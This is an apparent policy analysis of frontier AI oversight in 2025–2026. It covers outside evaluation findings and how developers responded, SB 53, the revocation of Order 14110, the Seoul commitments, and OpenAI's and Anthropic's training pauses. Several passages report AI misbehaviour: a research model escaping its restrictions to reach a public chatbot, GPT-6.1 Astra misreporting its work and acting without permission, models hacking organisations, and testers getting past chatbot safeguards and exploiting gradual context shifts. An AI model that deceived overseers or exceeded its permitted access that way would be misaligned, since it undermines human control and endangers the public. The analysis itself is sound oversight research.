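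California's SB 53 adopts key elements of an expert group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But the experts also warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification of companies' claims, in a passage quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group argues that without a strong verification requirement, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Bramble's 20% figure, for example, could be accurate, and neither the public nor the Attorney General could tell from the card that five attempts would have put the model over the threshold.

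## Whether developers act on what outside evaluators find

An outside tester who gave Bramble 4 five attempts at each laboratory task could find that it crosses the biological threshold, although its system card says it does not. Bramble might respond by adding filters, delaying its next release or disputing the test, or it might do nothing. SB 53 does not require a developer to fix a problem that an outsider finds, unless the developer has promised to in its safety framework.

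*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper, Singh and colleagues (Belfer Center, Harvard, 18 November 2026), examined 179 findings of significant risk for public evidence of how developers responded. Companies had documented a specific and proportionate response to only 25 of them.

### From 1,120 findings to 179

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They counted 1,120 distinct findings, or about 2.5 per report.

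| Stage | Findings | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
| Findings that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Findings with no adequate public response from the company | 154 | 86% |

Each of the 211 findings had to report evidence of a problem in an identifiable model or developer. This would exclude recommendations for better tests and bad results for unnamed chatbots. The problem also had to be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' public safety frameworks, so a company cannot easily reply that it never claimed to manage it. This requirement probably also excludes many findings about bias or privacy, which most frameworks do not treat as severe risks.

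Casper and colleagues excluded a further 32 findings that did not meet their criteria for significant risk. They set these criteria in advance, so they could not adjust them afterwards to make companies look better or worse.

They then looked for a company response, defined as a specific mitigation such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document the mitigation publicly and attribute it explicitly, and the mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk.

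### One finding through the coding

Suppose a university team publishes a report on Bramble 4 in March 2026. The report has three findings: the model does well on biology exams, its filters fail to stop a novice from getting serious help with a known weapon, and future tests should cover more languages. Only the filter failure is both adverse and empirical. The report names the model, and developers' frameworks treat this kind of help as a severe risk. If the finding also meets the criteria for significant risk, how it is coded depends on what Bramble does next.

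| Bramble's reaction | Weakness fixed? | Counted as a response? |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a new filter and credits the university | Yes | Yes |
| Announces the same filter without mentioning the university | Yes | No |
| Adds the filter and announces nothing | Yes | No |
| Thanks the university and promises to keep improving | No | No |
| Does nothing | No | No |

Bramble has made its users equally safe in the first three rows, but only the first would count. Proportionality is harder to judge. If Bramble credited the university but blocked only the exact questions in the university's report, a coder would have to decide whether such a narrow fix was adequate for a risk involving weapons.

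Real replies can be harder to classify. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of covert tests on the day the Belfer Center published its study. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and, in less than 12 hours of testing on each, obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The study ended in August, so it doesn't cover these findings, but its definitions can still be applied to them.

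GAO named the four platforms but did not say which platform produced which result. A coder could therefore link the general finding to all four companies, but could not link the detailed findings to any particular company. All four companies replied in writing and described their work to strengthen safeguards. A reply would count as a response only if it identified a specific fix for what GAO had found.

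Two of the companies also objected. Anthropic pointed out that the trials were too few for statistical significance, and GAO agreed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many requests, and asked where some details of the plans had come from. GAO maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided usable information. The definition of a response does not include reasoned objections, so a company that disputed a finding would get the same code as one that ignored it.

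### How many silent fixes would it take?

The 86% figure measures the absence of a visible, credited response. The share of problems that companies left unfixed could be much lower. Let *v* be the share of findings with a visible response, *f* the share that companies fixed, and *c* the share of those fixes that they announced and credited:

v = f × c

Casper and colleagues measured *v* at 14% (25 of 179), but nobody has measured *c*. If all 25 visible responses worked, the number of problems fixed would depend on *c* as follows.

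| Share of fixes that companies credit | Findings fixed, out of 179 | *f* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 14% |
| One in two | 50 | 28% |
| One in four | 100 | 56% |
| One in seven | 175 | 98% |

Companies may not disclose a fix for the same security and legal reasons that they say little about a model's risks. A company's own staff may also have found the problem first, and the company would then see no reason to credit an outsider for a fix it had already begun. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains that in-house tests let developers correct a model's weaknesses during training.

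Still, companies probably credit more than one fix in seven. Every finding in the study was already public, so a company that had fixed a problem would usually gain more from announcing the fix than from letting customers think the weakness remained. A substantial number of the 154 problems were probably never fixed, but the study cannot show how many.

The sample may also overrepresent unfixed problems. In testing before release, developers often fix what testers find and the testers try again, according to Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If Bramble repaired its filters during such testing, the evaluator might never publish the original problem, and the count would miss the repair. The count would also miss confidential findings that a company ignored, so the overall direction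 of the error is uncertain.

A company may also have a sound reason not to act on a finding. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Bramble might reasonably doubt that a weakness found in an artificial exercise would matter in ordinary use, but it could say so publicly, and the evaluator could then respond.

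Visible responses matter even if developers make many fixes without announcing them. Developers hold the data and logs that evaluators need, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so customers and legislators can't tell an unannounced fix from inaction. Casper and colleagues word their conclusion to reflect this, finding limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

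### Fixes that companies have credited to outsiders

The clearest public example of developers crediting outside evaluators with a fix came on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the American and British testing institutes. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. NIST stated that both companies had described concrete security improvements resulting from evaluations its centre carried out with UK AISI.

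The developers' ongoing relationship with the government testers probably made these fixes easier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the work began with consultations and grew into continuing tests at various stages of model development. Testers who return at a later stage can check whether an earlier fix worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes the testing as part of a continuing collaboration.

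These accounts are good evidence that government testing changed products, because the companies and the institutes agree about what happened. They are weaker evidence of how well the changes worked, because everyone involved had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, and the UK AI Security Institute welcomed the companies' posts on the day they appeared.

Anthropic has also credited the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, with helping it build a classifier, a program that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reported that the company was already running the classifier on Claude's traffic and that early data suggested it worked well in real conversations. Because the classifier came out of a joint project, a study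 that starts from published adverse findings could easily miss it.

OpenAI's reply to the incidents during outside cyber tests in July 2026 is a more doubtful case. OpenAI named the evaluators involved, promised clearer procedures for reporting and escalating incidents, and planned to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve how they all run dangerous tests. Most of these steps would make the tests safer without changing the models.

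In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI now monitors more widely.

The September 2025 fixes dealt with security flaws, which companies have strong reasons of their own to repair. An attacker could use such a flaw against paying customers, and repairing it need not delay a launch. A finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or deceives its users, could lead to months of extra work or lost sales. Companies may therefore respond less readily to such findings, and the credited cases are poor evidence of how they would respond.

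### What governments did with the findings

Casper and colleagues also found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the companies' 14%, because it covers a larger group of findings and a different kind of response.

The GAO tests may be followed up in a Senate hearing, which can embarrass a company into acting but does not require it to change any model. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. She said one of its first hearings would examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk.

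Some government responses are also hidden from the public. An official who read a worrying report might raise it privately with the developer or use it in a classified review. The count of 40 is therefore a minimum, though binding action is harder to hide because the company affected has to know about it and its customers often notice.

### Which duties from other industries would carry over?

Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders scrutinise AI less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that companies would respond more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, as other sectors do.

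A duty to respond would be the easiest to adopt. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. Federal law gives the Transportation Secretary 90 days to answer each recommendation the board sends to the department, and requires reasons for any refusal. A similar duty could work for a company. Bramble would have to respond publicly to the university's finding, either describing a fix or explaining why it didn't think one was necessary. This wouldn't require agreement on how safe a model should be, and it would let Bramble defend itself against a poor test. It would also remove most of the uncertainty about unannounced fixes.

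Developers with a duty to respond might write evasive letters if every admission could be used in court. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by the aviation scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability, as aviation does. The paper also values aviation's separation of airlines, regulators and investigators, because without it airlines tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. For AI, the protection would need limits. A law could stop a plaintiff from using Bramble's prompt admission against it, but still allow a penalty if Bramble admitted a serious weakness and then failed to fix it.

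Remedies from other industries work better for some AI models than for others. Food regulators can have a contaminated product taken off the shelves, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw or change it even faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Evaluators would need to find serious problems in such models before release, because requiring developers to fix them later would protect only people who chose to install the new version.

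Verification would help most in interpreting the 86% figure, because it would show whether companies had fixed the problems. It would also be difficult, because Bramble might have blocked the original questions and little else, so repeating them wouldn't be enough. Kumari describes an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026 that warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a request at first, then comply after the user gradually changes the context. The evaluator would have to try new approaches, which takes scarce time and skill.

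Drug regulation offers a model for follow-up. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) explains that companies keep monitoring a medicine after approval because trials miss some long-term effects and some groups of patients. AI models are also used by far more people, and in far more situations, after release than any tester can imitate. But an approved medicine's ingredients stay the same, whereas a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or filters in a day. A follow-up report would therefore have to record exactly which version the evaluator tested, and a good result might soon be out of date. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at operating plants, an approach that better suits a changing system and resembles the continuous embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues propose.

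Financial auditing depends on standards that AI evaluators do not yet have. In the United States, private bodies overseen by regulators write accounting standards, and auditors check company accounts against them. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, calls this structure relatively effective in *Financial Assurance* and records a proposal for similar boards to oversee and train AI auditors. NTIA's *Learning From Other Models* draws a warning from assessments of companies' environmental and social records, which is that evaluations using many factors and a variety of standards may not produce comparable or actionable results. AI evaluation currently resembles these assessments more than it resembles accounting, so an oversight board could enforce independence and honest reporting well before it could certify that a model was safe.

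Someone would also have to judge the companies' replies. New York's RAISE Act assigns incident reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the department lacks the necessary expertise. If Bramble replied that the university's test was flawed, officials would need to understand the test well enough to tell whether the objection was valid.

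## Separating government influence from other causes

It is hard to tell whether a government caused a developer to change its safety practices, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done otherwise. For example, a hypothetical developer, Bramble, might sign a government pledge in May to use outside testers and hire some in September. If Bramble had already agreed terms with those testers in April, the pledge didn't cause the hiring. If rivals that refused to sign also hired testers that autumn, the pledge probably had little effect. Officials may still be able to judge whether a developer's fix works without knowing why the developer made it.

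Some evidence comes close to showing what companies would have done without government influence. A company may reveal its earlier plan, as OpenAI did when Altman wrote that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 had replaced an open launch. If a government withdraws an instrument on a date that companies did not choose, researchers can compare the companies' practices before and after. They can also compare companies that accepted an instrument with similar companies that did not, if any exist.

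### After Order 14110 ended

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 helps isolate the order's effect because an election determined its timing. If the order had been sustaining developers' safety practices, some of those practices should have lapsed after the revocation.

| Practice | Before the revocation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the Commerce Department on training, security and red-teaming | A legal duty | No duty |
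| OpenAI's outside red-teaming | Under way since 2022 | Continued, with nine named evaluators for GPT-5 |
| Testing by the American government institute | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements with five developers by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's written promise of government access | Firm | Optional from April 2025, though access continued |
| Published safety frameworks | Three in METR's comparison of August 2024 | Twelve in METR's comparison of March 2025 |

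The legal duty to report is the only thing that clearly ended. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company kept sending officials the same information.

Red-teaming and government testing evidently could continue without the order. The order may still have influenced them, because a company may keep up a practice after the original reason for it has gone. The White House pledge also remained in place after the revocation, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the Seoul deadline fell three weeks later. That deadline probably explains much of the growth in published frameworks. The Commerce Department had never finished its permanent reporting rule, so the revocation removed a duty that was still being developed.

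OpenAI weakened its promise of government access three months after the order was revoked. Of the changes, this one best fits the idea that the order mattered. But OpenAI loosened other promises in the same revision, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### Signatories and the companies that did not sign

Three of the 20 Seoul signatories had a framework by the time of the summit, and 12 have one now, a rise from 15% to 60%. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published one. Subtracting the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories gives a crude estimate of the summit's effect:

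(60% − 15%) − (0% − 0%) = 45 percentage points

This estimate looks much weaker when one compares Chinese companies with each other. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, have not published one either, so signing made no visible difference among these five companies. The whole effect comes from companies outside China, where nearly every leading developer signed and there are hardly any non-signatories for comparison.

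A signatory's home country also mattered outside China. Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. All 20 had made the same promise, so something else must have affected whether they kept it. American developers largely share critics and a job market. Six of them also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has published technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments, according to Wang and colleagues.

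Companies also choose whether to sign. A developer that already has a safety team and a draft policy can easily promise to publish one, but a developer with neither would have to hire people first. Wang and colleagues suspected something similar of the companies that signed the White House pledge earliest.

Signing the EU's Code does not reliably indicate how open a company is. xAI signed the safety chapter, but Zhu found that it revised its framework in June 2026 without any public account of the changes. Meta, which declined to sign, had published an itemised changelog in April 2026. xAI may have explained its revision privately to the AI Office. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of regulation, because the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code.

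### Pauses and delays in 2026

No law explicitly required several of the most costly safety decisions of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two main reasons: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's own Preparedness Framework. It did not cite a law. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

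Another stoppage followed in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on the 20th, a research model that should have been offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most powerful models while it took further precautions.

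Eight days after that incident, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the reasons were that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so it did not lose all the work.

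OpenAI credited its own tests for this decision, but UK AISI published its unfavourable supply-chain finding about GPT-6 Astra on the same day. If the institute had shared that finding with OpenAI beforehand, the company could have become more cautious about a successor with a similar problem, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

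### Incidents, lawsuits, staff and money

Serious incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

But an incident does not determine how a company reacts. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It did not announce a similar pause. In August it argued that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were subject to the same Californian and European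 laws, so those laws cannot easily explain the difference either.

Liability is harder to assess. OpenAI's August pause came before California opened its formal investigation in September and sued in November. But lawyers could have warned of such a case as soon as the break-in became known, and continuing to train as before would have looked worse in court. Anthropic announced its delay two weeks after California sued OpenAI over unsafe testing, but did not cite the suit as a reason.

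Staff had been pressing for a slower pace since July. OpenAI researchers were among the signers of the petition "Pacing the Frontier". Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links OpenAI's more cautious stance in September to resignations and to warnings from former researchers.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that recruitment also spreads good practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression. Amodei is also an executive describing his own strategy, and there are no figures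 to check his account against. Still, a developer that competes for a few hundred specialists has an obvious reason to care what they think.

A simpler explanation for OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is that customers do not want to pay for an agent that misreports its work. Altman said the decision was part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that by 11 September it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. It may therefore have had less to gain from launching another popular model.

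Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, 11 days after its stock market debut. The rise cannot have caused a decision the company had already made, but executives may have expected investors to approve. One day's trading is also weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because other news can move a share price.

Competition usually has the opposite effect. Even if each developer might prefer that everyone slowed down, a company that slows alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut a company that spends more on safety, which puts steady pressure on voluntary commitments. This helps explain why Altman discussed coordinating a pause with other developers. It also makes the unilateral decisions of 2026 more informative, because the companies accepted a disadvantage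 that their rivals might not have shared.

### Did companies expect regulation?

A company that expects a rule may change its conduct to prepare for it or to persuade legislators that a strict one is unnecessary. In September 2026, companies had little new federal regulation to fear. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In Europe, officials had just agreed to cut back rules similar to those OpenAI wanted in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

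Existing law could have contributed to OpenAI's August pause. If OpenAI had trained Astra without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework requires at the Critical threshold, it might have faced a fine under SB 53 as well as criticism. The legal risk was uncertain because OpenAI complies with SB 53 through a separate document. The thresholds also predate SB 53, so the rule OpenAI cited as a reason for the pause came from the company rather than the law.

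The evidence that expected regulation played a part is stronger for Anthropic's delay. By 30 November, Democrats had won both houses of Congress and Representative Trahan had proposed a federal law that would leave stricter state laws in force. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps alongside an outline for legislation and described the steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". Possible regulation therefore seems to have mattered, though less as a threat than as something Anthropic hoped to bring about, since a company can more persuasively ask Congress to slow the whole industry if it has slowed down first.

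OpenAI also borrowed the idea of "safety cases" from regulated industries. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives initial guidelines for making a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. The company compared these arguments with the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. No AI law required OpenAI to adopt the method, but regulators in other fields had helped make it familiar.

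### How company practice became public policy

Ritchie and colleagues recount that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. When California's legislators made publishing a framework compulsory, they described it as an industry best practice. The practice thus began at a few companies, spread to others through the summit, and then became law.

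Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said when it announced its compliance framework that the law formalised "achievable transparency practices" that responsible developers already followed. It liked the law's flexibility for developers and its exemption for smaller companies. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had proposed a federal law with many of the same elements, including a public framework, a published report for each model and protection for whistleblowers. If SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic was already doing, it can hardly have changed much at the company, though it made those practices harder to drop.

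The law in turn changed company documents. OpenAI uses SB 53 and the EU AI Act to define which models its Frontier Governance Framework covers, and says it will update the document as legal requirements change. This is direct evidence that legislation produced a company document, even though companies came up with the idea of such documents.

### OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing

OpenAI supported existing state laws and also proposed a federal one. On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Order 14409, it published the proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which would use SB 53 and the similar New York and Illinois laws as a foundation. The federal law would require an evaluation by CAISI, the American testing centre, before the public release of the most capable models, and would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

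The centre would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release it. The developer would have to publish the centre's findings and its own response to them, which could be an improvement because few developers publicly answer outside findings. OpenAI also preferred a civilian testing centre to the National Security Agency, which Trump's order put in charge (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026).

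The law would set a deadline for the test. If the centre missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty, even if a shortage of staff or computers caused the delay. For example, if Congress allowed 30 days and the centre needed 45 to test Bramble 5 properly, the model could launch on day 31 with the evaluation unfinished. OpenAI responds that the duty should begin only once the centre has enough money and expertise, which could take a long time on its budget of $10 million a year.

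Two other parts of the proposal suit OpenAI. Federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks, and companies would have to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The Hugging Face break-in a month later involved both a released model and an unreleased one, so it's unclear whether the reporting requirement would have covered it.

A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, focuses on the fact that the centre could not block a release. The government could require Bramble to explain why it was launching a dangerous model, but could not stop the launch. OpenAI would argue that elected governments can add powers once they understand the technology better, and that publishing adverse findings would already put pressure on a company. That pressure would work best on developers that care about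 their reputation.

### Workable rules or rules that companies write for themselves?

Rules based on company practice are less likely to require a test nobody can run, because somebody has already tried to follow them. They can also hold other developers to a minimum that the leading ones have shown to be possible. Naver and Cohere, for example, had less expertise in catastrophic risks than Anthropic and could start from documents that Anthropic and others had published.

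The opposing view is that companies are assessing themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects that developers design the voluntary commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria, while people affected by a release cannot contest it. A law that copies a company's framework can also copy its omissions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, frameworks give less attention to harms such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. SB 53's framework requirement also omits those harms.

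Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has already written one framework for the law and another "for real". He worries that a less careful developer could satisfy a reporting rule without doing much about the risk. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

Companies want different rules, which weakens the suspicion that the industry simply dictates them. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety, but Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. He also proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. OpenAI's proposal would not give the testing centre that power. Critics have still accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, as Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and strict rules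 can favour large companies over small ones.

A good way to judge industry capture is to look at what was removed from a bill before it passed. Legislators dropped SB 53's requirement for outside assessment and cut its maximum fine per violation by 90%. Developers' lobbying may not have been the only reason, since Senator Wiener had to write something the governor would sign. Even so, the final law was much closer to what leading companies already did than the stronger draft was. Illinois later required yearly audits, which shows that legislators can go beyond the industry's starting point. It seems sensible for legislators to start from companies' existing practices, but not to let those practices determine what the law leaves out.

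### Ranking the claims of influence

The table lists the best-supported claims first. A claim ranks higher if a company revealed what it would otherwise have done, if the timing fits, and if few other causes could have produced the same result.

| Claim | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An export control directive took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market | A binding order and an immediate shutdown | Anthropic shut out more customers than the directive named |
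| A White House request delayed GPT-5.6 | Altman described the launch it replaced | He had some reason to blame the government |
| SB 53 and the AI Act led Anthropic and OpenAI to write compliance frameworks | The companies themselves cite legal requirements | Much of the content described existing practice |
| Government testers prompted security fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies and institutes agree on what happened | The companies might have found the flaws themselves |
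| Seoul led several companies to publish frameworks | Nine additional frameworks, most of them close to the deadline | Few comparable companies declined to sign |
| The 2023 White House pledge improved testing and reporting | Signatories can show that they kept about half of it | No scores from before the pledge |
| The EU's Code improved outside evaluation | Detailed rules on access and independence | Little public evidence of changed contracts or tests |
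| Order 14110 improved developers' testing | It required reports of red-team results | Testing began earlier and continued after the revocation |
| SB 53 made companies more open about revisions | A legal duty to justify material changes | The share of changes they did not fully announce did not fall |
| Expected regulation caused the pauses and delays of 2026 | Anthropic linked its steps to proposed legislation | OpenAI gave incidents and its own standards as reasons |

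Seoul's middle ranking is the most debatable. It could reasonably move up a place or two if Naver, Cohere and G42 would never have written a framework unprompted, or down if they were mainly copying Anthropic.

A low rank partly reflects secrecy, because Order 14110 and the Code both work largely through information that companies give to officials. Either could have changed what companies did without leaving public evidence. California's suit may improve the evidence about OpenAI's pauses, because the state can demand internal documents in court. Messages from July and August 2026 could show whether executives were discussing SB 53, a possible lawsuit or only the break-in when they decided to stop training.
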